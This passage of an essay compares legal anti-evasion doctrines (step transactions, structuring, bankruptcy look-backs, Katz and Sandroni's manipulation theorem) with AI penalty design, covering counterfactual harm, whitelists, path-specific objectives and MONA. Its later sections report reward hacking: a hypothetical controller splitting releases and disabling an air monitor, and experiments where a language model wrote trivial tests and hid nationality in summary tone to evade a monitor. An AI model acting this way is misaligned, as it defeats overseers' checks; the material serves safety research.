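The step transaction doctrine, which grew out of *Gregory*, allows a court to treat a series of related steps as one transaction and tax the result accordingly. In a 1938 case, a company had sold assets for cash and would have owed tax on the gain if it had used the cash to pay its creditors. Instead, it gave the cash to its shareholders, who agreed to pay the creditors. The Supreme Court taxed the company anyway, writing that a result "is not made a different result because reached by following a devious path" (quoted in Keinan, 2007, *Rethinking the Role of the Judicial Step Transaction Principle*).

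Courts use three tests to decide when to treat a series of steps as a single transaction. Suppose a tax applies to any gift of more than $10,000 from one person to another. A mother wants her son to have $20,000, so she gives $10,000 to him and $10,000 to her brother, who passes it on to the son.

Under the binding commitment test, a court merges the two gifts that go through the brother only if he was already obliged to pass the money on when he received it. Under the interdependence test, it merges them if the first gift would have been pointless without the second. Under the end result test, it merges them if the mother planned from the outset to get the money to her son this way. The tests can give different answers:

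| What happened | Binding commitment | Interdependence | End result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The brother signed a contract to pass the money on | Merge | Merge | Merge |
| They had an unwritten understanding, and she had no other reason to give him money | Keep separate | Merge | Merge |
| She wanted to help him through a bad year, and they planned that he would pay her son later | Keep separate | Keep separate | Merge |
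| He decided on his own, a year later, to give her son $10,000 | Keep separate | Keep separate | Keep separate |

The binding commitment test comes from a 1968 case in which the taxpayers, not the government, wanted the steps merged. A company, Pacific, had sold its shares in another company to its own shareholders at a discount, in two offers. The discount was tax-free only if Pacific distributed all the shares, so two buyers in the first offer argued that both offers were one transaction. The Supreme Court disagreed because Pacific had not promised to make the second offer. Courts have rarely used the test since. One appeals court observed that if courts always required a binding commitment, taxpayers could escape the doctrine by not making one.

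That court applied the other two tests in 1983 to a life insurer that had taken over two rivals. The insurer's owners had set up a holding company, which bought the rivals, moved their policies and assets to the insurer, and dissolved them. The insurer claimed the tax advantages of a reorganization. The court found that each step led inevitably to the next, which satisfied the interdependence test. The insurer's documents and a strategy it had followed for over twenty years showed that it had wanted the rivals' assets all along, which satisfied the end result test.

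Outcomes under the step transaction doctrine are hard to predict, partly because federal appeals courts disagree about what to examine. According to Sancilio, some look at whether each step makes sense by itself, while others look for a plan behind the whole series. When courts merge steps, they can disregard one that happened, but they can't tax a person for one that never took place. Keinan found that the tax authorities had come to use the doctrine mainly as a backup argument, because they had more trouble winning with it than with the broader doctrine of economic substance. Congress wrote the economic substance doctrine into the tax code in 2010. Where it applies, a transaction must both meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position and have a substantial purpose apart from tax.

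Tax advisers use the same tests to decide what to avoid. The Tax Adviser's *A walk through the step-transaction doctrine* (2021) recommends making no binding commitment to later steps, having no understanding with the other parties about the final result, and including unrelated parties. It also warns that courts are more likely to merge steps taken over a short period. A planner who follows this advice will choose a slower route with more outsiders. But the article also recommends giving each step its own business purpose and some real economic risk, which makes detours more expensive and some no longer worth taking.

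The tests are less useful against the chemical plant's eleven small releases of solvent. After the first release, nothing commits the controller to a second. Each release saves some treatment costs even without the others, so the interdependence test would keep them separate. Only the end result test would merge them, and only if the owners could show that the controller had planned the whole series.

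### Nine and a half thousand dollars at a time

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, under a law Congress passed in 1970 because criminals were moving money through banks. Customers could avoid a report by splitting a transaction, so in 1986 Congress made it an offense to "structure" transactions for the purpose of evading the reporting requirement. The offense depends on a person's reason for splitting the money, however small the pieces are, and the rule doesn't lower the $10,000 threshold or add up transactions over a fixed period.

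The U.S. Supreme Court case *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) concerned Waldemar Ratzlaf, a gambler who lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Reno casino on October 20, 1988. The casino gave him a week to pay. He returned with $100,000 in cash and learned that the casino would have to report any cash payment above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's check without a report. The casino lent him a limousine and an employee to take him to local banks. The banks also had to report large cash transactions, so he bought checks for $9,500 each at different banks and used them to pay off $76,000 of the debt. A few weeks later, he gave three other people cash to buy more checks for him.

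Ratzlaf admitted that he had split the money to avoid the reports, but argued that he hadn't known this was illegal. The trial judge told the jury that his ignorance didn't matter, and the jury convicted him. The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. The criminal penalty applied to anyone "willfully violating" the rule. Since the rule already required a purpose of evading reports, the majority reasoned that "willfully" had to add a further requirement that the person knew structuring was illegal.

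The majority also thought people could have innocent reasons for structuring. The owner of a small business might take $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once a week, to reduce the risk of a tax audit. Someone else might fear that bank reports would attract burglars, or want to hide money from a former spouse. In 1873 the court had seen nothing illegal in paying a $20 debt with two $10 checks to avoid a two-cent stamp duty on checks of $20 or more.

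Justice Blackmun, writing for the four dissenters, replied that ignorance of the law is generally no defense. He argued that anyone who structures a transaction on purpose knows that the government regulates large cash payments. The dissenters feared that the decision would make most structuring cases difficult or impossible to prosecute. The majority answered that juries could infer a defendant's knowledge from the defendant's conduct.

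Congress sided with the dissent and removed the willfulness requirement from the structuring offense. The change took effect on September 23, 1994, about eight months after the decision, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sample Instruction*. Prosecutors now have to prove only that the defendant acted to evade the reports, so the business owner with $9,500 is presumably guilty. The government never claimed that Ratzlaf's cash came from crime, so the rule can punish someone for avoiding a report even when the report would have revealed nothing harmful.

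### Payments before a bankruptcy

Bankruptcy law instead uses fixed look-back periods. The owner of a failing company might have it repay a friend's loan in full, leaving the other creditors with almost nothing. Under the US Bankruptcy Code, a trustee can generally recover such a payment if the company made it within 90 days before the bankruptcy filing, or within a year if the creditor was an insider, such as a director. A separate rule covers fraudulent transfers made within two years before the filing. These periods are counted back from the filing, unlike the year-and-a-day rule for homicide, which ran forward from the injury.

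The 90-day rule doesn't require proof of motive, which makes it easier to apply than the structuring offense. But it gives the owner a reason to pay the friend sooner. *Circumvention of Law and the Hidden Logic Behind it* (Katz and Sandroni, 2022) notes that people who favor certain creditors far enough ahead of bankruptcy can often escape the rule on fraudulent transfers.

Acting early has a drawback, however, because the company might survive. Suppose that favoring the friend is worth 50 points to the owner if the company fails and nothing if it doesn't, and that losing the cash early subtracts 10 points. Three months ahead, when failure looks 90% likely, the payment is worth 45 − 10 = 35 points. Two years ahead, when failure looks only 10% likely, it is worth 5 − 10 = −5 points, so the owner keeps the cash. A long look-back period can therefore deter people even though it doesn't cover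 payments made before it begins. It works less well against a good forecaster, because an owner who could be 90% sure of the failure two years ahead would still gain 35 points by paying then.

### Four responses to evasion

*Good Faith and Law Evasion* (Buell, 2011) makes much the same distinction between deterrence and displacement, then compares four ways to respond to evasion.

Lawmakers can tolerate indirect routes. Buell considers this a mistake when much of the harmful activity takes place near the edge of a rule, or moves there. For the plant, tolerating them would mean accepting the eleven small releases.

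Lawmakers can also keep adding narrow rules, as Yudkowsky's imaginary programmers did with one drug after another. This is expensive, and the rules may always lag behind new ways around them. Or they can adopt a broad standard, such as a ban on any "unreasonable" release. A broad standard inevitably covers some people who don't deserve punishment, and it gives officials wide discretion over whom to pursue. Buell (2008), in *The Upside of Overbreadth*, describes how narrow rules can turn into broad ones. People with money to spend on avoidance change their conduct, officials extend the rules to reach them, and the cycle repeats. Lawmakers can't simply cut the rules back afterward, because that would free some of the people the rules ought to reach.

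Buell prefers the remaining approach, which is to identify evaders by their state of mind. Some good-faith doctrines already do this, and Buell thinks criminal and corporate law could use them more. The structuring offense, which works similarly, shows two drawbacks of the approach. People with fairly harmless reasons can have the forbidden purpose, and prosecutors have to prove what someone was thinking. Ratzlaf's purpose was easy to prove, because a casino official had told him about the reporting rule and he then bought checks for just under the limit. Someone who split up deposits over several years, with a plausible business reason for each one, would be much harder to convict.

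### Law as a list of permitted choices

Katz, a law professor, and Sandroni, an economist, argue that no reasonable legal system can stop all evasion, even if enforcement is perfect, the laws are carefully drafted, and nobody lies or hides anything. They describe a legal system as a function L that takes the set A of options open to a person and returns L(A), the set of options the person may legally choose. L(A) always contains at least one option.

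The main example is duress, a defense for someone who commits a crime under a serious threat. If a gang wants a person to help rob a bank, a threat of severe pain would excuse helping, but the threat of losing a treasured manuscript would not.

| Options available | Legal options |
|---|---|
| Help with the robbery, or suffer severe pain | Either |
| Suffer severe pain, or lose the manuscript | Either |
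| Help with the robbery, or lose the manuscript | Lose the manuscript |
| All three | Suffer severe pain, or lose the manuscript |

A person with all three options is not legally allowed to help with the robbery. But suppose this person would rather rob a bank than lose the manuscript, and so locks it in a vault that nobody can open in time. Only the robbery and the pain remain, and helping with the robbery is now legal. Katz and Sandroni call this manipulation by contraction, which means making an illegal option legal by removing other options while leaving at least one previously legal option available. Someone who provokes a fight in a place with no exit does the same thing, since killing in self-defense may be legal only when escape is impossible.

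Manipulation by expansion works by adding an option. Suppose a landowner sells the same land to three buyers. The first forgets to record the purchase in the land register. The second records it despite knowing about the first sale. The third knows nothing about the first sale and records last. The first buyer has a better claim than the second, who acted in bad faith. The second has a better claim than the third, because the second recorded earlier. The third has a better claim than the first, who never recorded. If the first buyer would win a case involving all three, that buyer can turn a losing case against the third into a winning one by bringing the second into court.

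A legal system resists both kinds of manipulation exactly when it ranks every possible option on one scale and permits only the highest-ranked options available, with ties allowed. Katz and Sandroni call this the Manipulation Theorem and credit the underlying result to the economist Amartya Sen. (Definitions 3 and 4 in their 2022 draft say "expansion" twice where one of the two should say "contraction".)

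The duress rules can't come from such a scale. The law permits either robbery or pain, so those two options would have to rank equally. It also permits either pain or the loss of the manuscript, so those two would have to rank equally as well. Robbery and the loss of the manuscript would then rank equally too, but when those are the two options, the law permits only the loss of the manuscript.

Lawmakers could remove the contradiction by changing any of the three rules for pairs. They could abolish duress as a defense to robbery, let people rob banks to save manuscripts, or require people to give up a manuscript rather than suffer pain, but none of these options is attractive. Katz and Sandroni think any reasonable law will leave people free to make choices that affect only themselves and excuse harm to others more readily when the alternative is worse for the person choosing. In the duress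 example, those two principles alone produce the contradiction.

They also prove that combining legal doctrines can create the problem. Suppose there are at least three options and two doctrines, and the law follows the doctrines that apply to a case whenever they agree. Even if nobody could manipulate either doctrine alone, any general method of combining them can produce a system open to both kinds of manipulation. In the land sales, for example, the rules about recording and bad faith are each sensible but together form a circle.

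### Why anti-evasion rules reward an earlier start

Lawmakers could deny the duress defense to anyone who locked the manuscript away after receiving the threat. A person who expected a threat would then lock it away beforehand. If the law also covered the month before the threat, the person would have to act two months before. Katz and Sandroni observe that each such rule removes the reward for evasion at one time but rewards people for starting earlier. People can also make their preparations less direct. A company can loosen its connection to a worker until the law treats the worker as an independent contractor, and the company may then not be liable for what the worker does.

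A counting window rewards late harm, but a rule against preparations rewards an early start, and the harm itself can be immediate.

In Katz and Sandroni's model, a person first chooses a set of options and later chooses an option from that set. Evasion is impossible only if the law is "strict", meaning that each option is either always legal or always illegal, whatever the alternatives were and however the person came to face them. If a law is not strict, some option is illegal in one set and legal in another, so a person who wants that option can choose the set where it is legal.

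A law that ranks options on one scale doesn't meet this standard. Suppose lawmakers required people to give up a manuscript rather than suffer pain, and ranked pain and robbery equally below that. The law would satisfy the Manipulation Theorem's condition, but locking the manuscript away would still make the robbery legal. The definition of contraction excludes this case because locking the manuscript away removes the only option that was legal before.

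Strict laws would be harsh. In one of Katz and Sandroni's examples, a criminal threatens to reveal embarrassing secrets unless the victim opens a safe. The victim destroys the key, and the criminal becomes violent. Killing the criminal would have been illegal while the victim could still open the safe, and under a strict law it would remain illegal after the key was gone, however badly the criminal was about to hurt the victim. A strict law couldn't even excuse acts outside a person's control, because people could arrange to lose control.

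The theorem shows that some evasion is always possible under a law that isn't strict, but it doesn't show how common or difficult that evasion is. As the bankruptcy example suggests, a rule that forces people to start two years early may stop most of them. The model also leaves out people's reasons, so it treats someone who locked the manuscript away for safekeeping the same as someone who did it to get a legal excuse. Courts can try to distinguish the two, as Buell recommends, and the theorem doesn't show that courts must fail.

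### Is it wrong to use a loophole?

In *A Theory of Loopholes* (2010), Katz compares most loopholes to tactics in voting. He rejects the usual explanation for them, which is that a rule's wording never quite matches its purpose, so people can obey the words and defeat the purpose. A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow implies that under any halfway decent voting rule, someone can influence the result by controlling which proposals come to a vote and in what order. Katz concludes that a lawyer who exploits a loophole deserves no more criticism than a shrewd parliamentarian who does this, and that nobody should try to stop the lawyer.

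Religious practice offers another argument against the usual explanation that loopholes result from careless drafting. Some lenders avoided a religious ban on interest by buying an asset from the borrower and selling it back at a higher price, payable later. *Why What Everybody Thinks About Loopholes Must Be Wrong*, a post on the law blog Volokh Conspiracy, points out that devout people who use such devices don't think they are exploiting a mistake God made in drafting the commandments.

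Katz's view seems most convincing in the land dispute. If the law favors the first buyer when all three are in court, it is hard to say what purpose the first buyer defeats by bringing in the second. Generalizing from such cases, Katz and Sandroni argue that a legal system without a single ranking has no overall goal, so its officials have trouble explaining why an anti-evasion rule is an improvement. The published version of their paper, *Circumvention of Law and the Hidden Logic Behind It* (2023), keeps this conclusion.

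Some loopholes are still harmful. The plant's owners have at least a partial ranking of outcomes, because they prefer fewer deaths to more. A plan that replaces four deaths on the register with four deaths elsewhere defeats that preference.

### What carries over to penalty design

The plant's original score, J = U − λN, gives every plan a number that doesn't depend on which other plans are available, so adding or removing options can't change how two plans compare. The theorems are about people who choose their options in order to change what is permitted. They don't address harm that a rule fails to count, such as the solvent deaths, and even a strict rule can miss harm in that way. The 10-kilogram spill limit has no exceptions, so nobody could evade it in Katz and Sandroni's sense, but the controller can still get around it by splitting its releases.

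One of their own examples belongs with the uncounted harms. A manufacturer is liable for accidents caused by its employees' occasional, inevitable carelessness. It then replaces the employees with the best available machine, which has just as many accidents and hurts just as many people. The manufacturer is no longer liable, because neither negligence nor a defect caused the new accidents.

The theorems become relevant when a penalty has exceptions. Suppose the owners deduct 1,000 points for dumping waste, except when the treatment equipment has broken down and storing the waste would cause an explosion. Without the deduction, dumping is worth 50 points more than treatment. The controller can skip maintenance until the equipment fails, then dump the waste without penalty. If the owners withdraw the exception when the controller has skipped maintenance in the thirty days before a breakdown,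 it can skip maintenance earlier and wait for a breakdown after the thirty days have passed.

The owners can drop the exception and deduct 100 points for dumping and 10,000 for an explosion, whatever the circumstances. If treatment scores 0, dumping scores 50 − 100 = −50. The controller then treats the waste when the equipment works and dumps it when the only alternative is an explosion. It also has a reason to give up as many as 50 points to prevent a breakdown that would otherwise be certain. In criminal law this remedy would be unfair, and a court would hesitate to punish a person for an unavoidable act, but taking points from a controller doesn't raise the same concern. Designers can therefore use fixed penalties in many places where lawmakers need exceptions.

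A fixed penalty on every release at the site, whoever causes it, raises Turner's dilemma about contractors again. Designers use baselines partly to avoid such side effects, but a baseline makes the penalty depend on circumstances again. The agent can sometimes change those circumstances first, as Krakovna's car does when it accelerates toward the crossing. The theorems don't cover this case directly, but the tactic is similar to choosing one's options in advance.

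Buell's preferred approach is harder to apply to a simple optimizer, which has no purpose beyond its score. Designers can still test whether a plan depends on a rule's exact threshold by changing the threshold and running the search again. If the owners lower the spill limit from 10 kilograms to 5, the controller will switch from eleven releases of 9.1 kilograms to twenty-one of about 4.8, and it will still gain 10 points by dumping. This shows that it is fitting its releases to the limit. A controller that had actually reduced its leaks to meet the old limit might also respond to a new one, so the owners would also need to compare the total waste reaching the river.

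## Measuring caused harm, listing permitted changes, and limiting long plans

If the plant's owners could measure the harm the controller caused, they wouldn't have to guess what it was aiming at. They would count a death whenever the worker would otherwise have lived, no matter how late it came or who employed the worker. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives a formula for this. Instead of measuring harm, designers can also penalize every change they haven't permitted, or remove the agent's reason to plan along certain routes.

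### Two drugs with the same death rate

Richens and colleagues imagine a disease that kills half of the people who go untreated. A gentle drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. A risky drug cures 80% and kills 20%. With either drug 80% of patients survive, so an objective that counts deaths gives both the same score. But the deaths have different causes:

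| Out of 100 patients | Gentle drug | Risky drug |
|---|---|---|
| Would have lived untreated, and live | 50 | 40 |
| Would have lived untreated, but die | 0 | 10 |
| Would have died untreated, but live | 30 | 40 |
| Would have died untreated, and die | 20 | 10 |

Only the patients who would have lived untreated but die count as harmed. In general, let W be how well off a person is after an action, and W* how well off the same person would have been under some default action, which here is no treatment. Then

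harm = average of max(0, W* − W),

where the average covers everything that might have happened under the default, given what did happen. Benefit is the average of max(0, W − W*). If living is worth 1 and dying 0, the risky drug has a harm of 0.1 and a benefit of 0.4, while the gentle drug has a harm of 0 and a benefit of 0.3.

Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both drugs. Richens and colleagues prove that this difference always equals the gain in average welfare over the default, so an optimizer that maximizes average welfare will accept any harm in exchange for an equal benefit. They therefore subtract an extra penalty:

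score = W − λ × harm.

The gentle drug then scores 0.8 and the risky one 0.8 − 0.1λ, so any λ above zero favors the gentle drug. For the solvent vapor that caused 700 cancers and prevented 200, the formula sensibly counts 700 cancers as harm, although health statistics would show only 500 extra cases.

A simpler rule would penalize every bad outcome, whoever caused it. Richens and colleagues illustrate the problem with an investor, Alice, who has put $80 into the stock market and expects a return of $100, give or take $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by anything from 0 to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10, or cancel the investment and give back the $80. An assistant that maximizes the average return multiplies the investment by 20, which turns a possible loss of $100 into one of $2,000. An assistant penalized for variation in the return never makes the $10 trade,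 however large the penalty. With a large enough penalty, it cancels the investment, because it is penalized for ordinary market swings as if it had caused them. An assistant penalized for causing harm, measured against leaving the investment alone, never lowers Alice's expected return.

Adjusting an ordinary objective, for example by deducting extra points for deaths after the risky drug, doesn't reliably achieve the same result. If the manufacturers change the formulas so that the two drugs swap properties, survival is still 80% with each, but the deduction now steers patients toward the drug that kills. Richens and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, every objective based only on actions, circumstances and outcomes has this weakness. Some change in how outcomes arise will make it favor a needlessly harmful action, even if the system retrains after the change. Event penalties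 are usually objectives of this kind. The theorem doesn't establish how likely such a change is.

Richens and colleagues also applied their formula to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic, using a model fitted to data from clinical trials. They counted a patient as harmed if the patient's symptoms were worse than they would have been without the drug. Lowering the dose from the one with the largest average effect reduced expected harm by 90% and the average effect by only 2%. With λ set at 100, the best dose fell from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams a day. These figures come from the model, and nobody tested the lower doses on patients for this purpose.

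### Direct harm and total harm

The formula needs a causal model, which sets out what affects what and how. An action can affect a person along several paths. Total harm includes the effects along every path when the default replaces the action. Direct harm includes only the effect along the arrow straight from the action to the outcome, with everything in between held as it actually was. Indirect harm includes only the effects along paths that run through something in between.

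Suppose the controller offers contractors a bonus for working dangerously fast, and one of them dies. Without the bonus they would have worked more slowly and nobody would have died, so the total harm is one death. To calculate the direct harm, the owners consider a case where there is no bonus but the contractors work just as fast. The contractor still dies, so the direct harm is zero. A penalty on direct harm alone would therefore again allow what Turner called scapegoating. A penalty on total harm covers every route to harm in the model, whether through a contractor, a subagent or ten years of illness.

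Total harm can also give the wrong answer, by counting a harmful act as harmless when something worse would have happened without it. In one of Richens and colleagues' examples, Bob has $2 and a thief named Eve is about to take all of it. Alice steals $1 first, which scares Eve off. Bob ends up a dollar better off than if Alice had done nothing, so her total harm is zero. Her direct harm, calculated as if Eve would have stayed away regardless, is $1, which fits most people's view of the theft. But suppose Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, too far away to stop her, shoots him to spare him the pain. The causal model is the same, yet here total harm seems the better measure. Richens and colleagues conclude that no single choice of causal paths suits every case.

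An optimizer could create such a case deliberately. Suppose the controller sets a timer to dump the waste at midnight, then dumps it by hand at eleven. Without the timer, the waste would still reach the river at eleven, and without the dumping by hand, it would get there at midnight. Judged separately, neither act causes any harm beyond the hour's difference. To detect the harm, the owners have to compare the whole plan with a default that contains neither act. Richens and colleagues work mainly with single actions and leave long sequences, where slow routes are most likely, as an extension.

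Another proposal, by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, would count Alice the thief as causing harm. Roughly, it counts an action as harmful if the person ends up badly off and would have been better off under a different action, with some other facts held fixed. Richens and colleagues object with the case of a drowning soldier. His officer doesn't try to rescue him, and an enemy sharpshooter kills him. If the officer had tried, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier instead. The proposed definition can hold fixed the fact that the second sharpshooter didn't fire. A rescue would then have worked, so the definition counts the officer's inaction as harmful even though he couldn't have prevented the death. The objection seems right for this case, although a definition that counts too many actions as harmful may be less dangerous in a penalty than one that misses deliberate evasion.

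### Choosing the default and trusting the model

The amount of harm depends heavily on the default. Suppose medical guidelines require the gentle drug, and a doctor gives the patients nothing. If the default is the gentle drug, the harm is 0.3, because 30 in every 100 patients die who would have lived. It is zero if the default is no treatment, which seems right for a passing stranger who also did nothing. Richens and colleagues leave the choice of default to whoever is asking about the harm.

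For the plant, safe running is a reasonable default. If the owners instead used last year's routine, and it already exposed workers to solvent, repeating it would count as harmless however many people it killed. The default also shouldn't be "normal practice" if the controller can change what is normal. Impact measures have similar trouble with baselines, but a harm penalty doesn't punish an agent for curing cancer, because it counts only changes that leave somebody worse off. To use this penalty, the owners have to decide how well off each person is in each outcome.

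The causal model is a bigger problem. A perfect trial of the two drugs would give the same survival rate for both, so it couldn't show which drug was killing people. The survival rates show only that each drug's harm is between 0 and 0.2, and narrowing that range requires assumptions about how the drugs work. Richens and colleagues mostly assume that the model is known, although they describe how to calculate an upper limit on harm when it isn't. A cautious designer could penalize that upper limit, but it is 0.2 for both drugs, so the penalty wouldn't favor the gentle one.

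A model can also omit a path. If the owners' model has no arrow from solvent to illness, the calculated total harm from slow exposure is zero, and slow exposure still scores 90.

### Listing permitted changes

Designers who don't know how a harm might arise can instead list the changes an agent is allowed to make. Turner proposed such a whitelist in 2018, before attainable utility preservation. Its entries are changes in objects, such as a vase moving from beside a conveyor belt onto it, and the agent loses points for any change that isn't listed. The agent is penalized for breaking a vase even if nobody thought to forbid it, because "whole vase becomes broken vase" isn't on the list. Forgetting an entry in a whitelist usually just makes the agent less useful, whereas a harm left off a list of harms goes unpenalized.

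Krakovna's main objection was that stepwise comparisons miss delayed harm. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt that later breaks it, the agent is penalized only if putting the vase there is itself an unlisted change. The designers could leave that change off the list of permitted changes, but in a vase factory the agent has to use the belt to move each vase to the next stage of production. So for every task, the designers would need to know what each permitted change leads to.

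An agent could also use permitted changes to affect the world through processes too complicated for anyone to predict. Turner's remedy is to run simulations indefinitely, but this requires the kind of accurate causal model that was already difficult to supply for a harm penalty.

The number of combinations makes this worse. Suppose the plant's owners permit 20 changes, such as opening a vent or starting a pump, and check that each one is safe by itself. There are 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, possible ten-step plans using those changes, and one of them might send solvent vapor into the canteen. If the list applied in all circumstances, like a strict law, the controller couldn't gain by first creating an exception, but harmless changes could still add up to a harmful plan.

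Krakovna also expected a whitelist to stop an agent from finding new solutions to complex tasks, where designers don't know in advance which actions they want. Letting the agent ask people about unlisted changes would help. Turner thought excessive caution was fairly harmless if the agent could ask. He worried more that an intelligent agent might pursue extreme results through permitted changes or exploit technicalities in how it recognized objects. For instance, if the plant's software has only one category for living workers, it won't register solvent exposure as a change, because a worker with solvent in the blood is still a living worker.

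### Removing a path from the score

Harm penalties and whitelists penalize an agent for damage but let it keep whatever it gains. Another approach withholds gains that come through a particular part of the world. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) designed this approach in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* for what they call delicate states. These are states, such as a person's political beliefs, that are hard to write a reward for and easy to damage through deliberate action.

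Consider a service that recommends articles and earns a point for every click. Its recommendations affect its reward along two paths:

recommendation → click

recommendation → reader's tastes → later clicks

The service can find articles that suit a reader, or it can make the reader's tastes more predictable. It has an incentive to control those tastes only if a path runs from its action through them to its reward. Designers can't stop recommendations from influencing people, but they can remove the influence from the score. They calculate

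score of action a = reward if the agent does a, but tastes develop as they would under a default policy.

The default might be random recommendations. Changing someone's tastes then earns the service nothing.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point. A short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The path-specific score is calculated as if the person never moves, so the short path counts as blocked and the agent goes the long way. If the person has fallen into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path and earns 10 points. The score gives the agent no reason to push the person in or to rescue them.

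When the path-specific agent acted at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then used the empty path. The researchers evaluated the agents using a score that the agents never saw, which deducted 11 points for pushing. On that score, the ordinary agent averaged −1, the path-specific agent 1, and the path-specific agent with random actions 0.9.

This approach could help with Turner's dilemma about contractors. If the plant's owners calculate the controller's score as if the contractors had behaved as they would by default, the controller gains nothing by paying them to take risks or by locking them out. But it also has no reason to warn them about a gas leak.

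The solvent case is harder because the deaths are a side effect of production, not a means to it. Removing the path through workers' health leaves slow exposure worth 90 points. It also removes any penalty for deaths, since a death affects the score only through a worker's health, so the controller would run the plant hot for 100 points.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can harm a delicate state even without an incentive to do so. Their method is safe only if the state is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. They tested the method in a simulated recommendation service with ten types of reader and ten types of article, where readers became more interested in whatever they were shown. The path-specific score slowed the change in readers' tastes with little loss of accuracy. Tastes still changed, however, and did so somewhat even under random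 recommendations. Accurate recommendations speed up the change because they show readers the same topics more often.

Designers also have to draw the causal diagram and decide which states are delicate. Beyond a single step, experiments alone generally can't show how much of an effect travels along a given path, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions to calculate the score.

### Rewarding a forecast instead of an outcome

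Instead of removing one path at a time, designers can train an agent so that later rewards don't reinforce its earlier actions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call their version Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning favors the action with the largest value of

reward now + expected later rewards.

MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's opinion:

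reward now + overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be.

The overseer can be a person, a model or a written rule, but the forecast must not depend on what the action actually leads to.

This discourages long detours because the agent doesn't learn from later rewards. Unlike a lower discount factor, it doesn't reduce the weight of late harm, since the overseer can still consider harm decades away.

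Suppose the controller could disable an air monitor, losing 2 points, and later earn an extra 50 points from work that the monitor would have caught. Ordinary training reinforces this plan because it gains 48 points overall. Under MONA, disabling the monitor scores −2 plus the overseer's approval, and the later 50 points are not counted. This removes the incentive as long as disabling the monitor doesn't look useful to the overseer, even if the overseer never discovers the controller's plan.

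Farquhar and colleagues call such a plan a multi-step reward hack because no single step in it would be enough. They use a causal diagram to prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It does have an incentive to influence the current approval, perhaps by making a bad action look good.

Slow exposure is a different kind of plan, because the plant sells its output immediately and only the deaths come later. MONA removes the incentive for plans whose payoff comes late, but it does not necessarily prevent late harm. A MONA controller would still earn 90 points for slow exposure unless the overseer foresaw the deaths.

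### Three experiments with MONA

In the first two experiments, the researchers trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, on two-step tasks. Both training methods used the same rewards, but only ordinary training let the reward for the second step reinforce the first step.

In one programming task, the model wrote ten tests for a problem and then a program to pass them. It earned points for writing valid, correct tests and for the share of its own tests that its program passed, but not for how well the tests covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary model was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a list-sorting problem, every test used the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and the program returned its input unchanged. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned less of the measured reward than the ordinary model but did better on high-quality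 hidden tests.

The researchers had instructed the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it. The result is therefore better evidence about the two methods than about how often programming models cheat this way.

In the other task, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the summary. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that the correct decision matched the applicant's finances 70% of the time and nationality 100% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so a model that used only finances could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points.

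The ordinary model scored above 0.4 and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to describe the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English, and then to infer the nationality from the tone. The MONA model scored about 0.4. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply, but the MONA model's did not. The reward never included this check, so training did not teach the model to evade it, as with a detector kept out of training.

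The loan result is not clear evidence that a penalty drives a model to an indirect route. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but it still hid the information in the tone. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training began. If so, the reward for accurate decisions made it use nationality, and it did so indirectly because of its earlier habits.

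The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, is a game on a four-by-four grid. The agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole, loses 0.01 points per move, and has 50 moves. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so the agent should deliver only one box. But it can first block the camera's view with a box and then deliver both. This is closer to a slow detour than the cheats in the coding experiments are, because it takes more moves than the intended solution and the extra reward comes only at the end.

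The researchers' released data, as reported by Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, show a large difference for agents that used a neural network:

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Delivered one box as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

MONA also worked when the agent was already blocking the camera every time at the start of training. The agent unlearned the trick, so MONA does more than keep an agent from discovering it.

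Farquhar and colleagues also let a simpler version of the agent plan several moves ahead. The further it could plan, the more often it blocked the camera. When they changed the game so that blocking the camera took two or three boxes, the agent could plan further before it started to cheat. A limit on planning therefore needs to be shorter than the shortest harmful detour, and designers usually won't know how long that is outside a small game.

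### When the forecast depends on outcomes

The overseer's forecast matters as much as the short planning horizon. In one version of the loan task, the researchers based approval on what happened when a separate, unchanging copy of the model read the summary and made the decision. The model in training no longer made that decision, but it learned to write summaries whose tone led the copy to use nationality. This was the same two-step hack, except that a different system carried out the second step, much as Armstrong's robot left the work to a subagent.

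Farquhar and colleagues therefore arrange forecasts by how much they depend on outcomes. At the safest end, the overseer asks whether an action would help if the overseer had to finish the task personally. This is very restrictive, so they expect it will often be better for the overseer to judge how useful the action is assuming the agent will continue the task, but without seeing what the agent does next. At the other end, the overseer waits for the outcome and rewards it, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

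A more accurate forecaster can make things worse when the score it predicts is flawed. Suppose the overseer asks a prediction market how much reward a loan summary will lead to. Traders might notice the nationality hidden in the summary's tone and predict a high reward without explaining why. The overseer would then approve the hack without understanding it. Greater accuracy would have helped if the overseer had asked about harm instead of reward.

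### The price of short-sighted training

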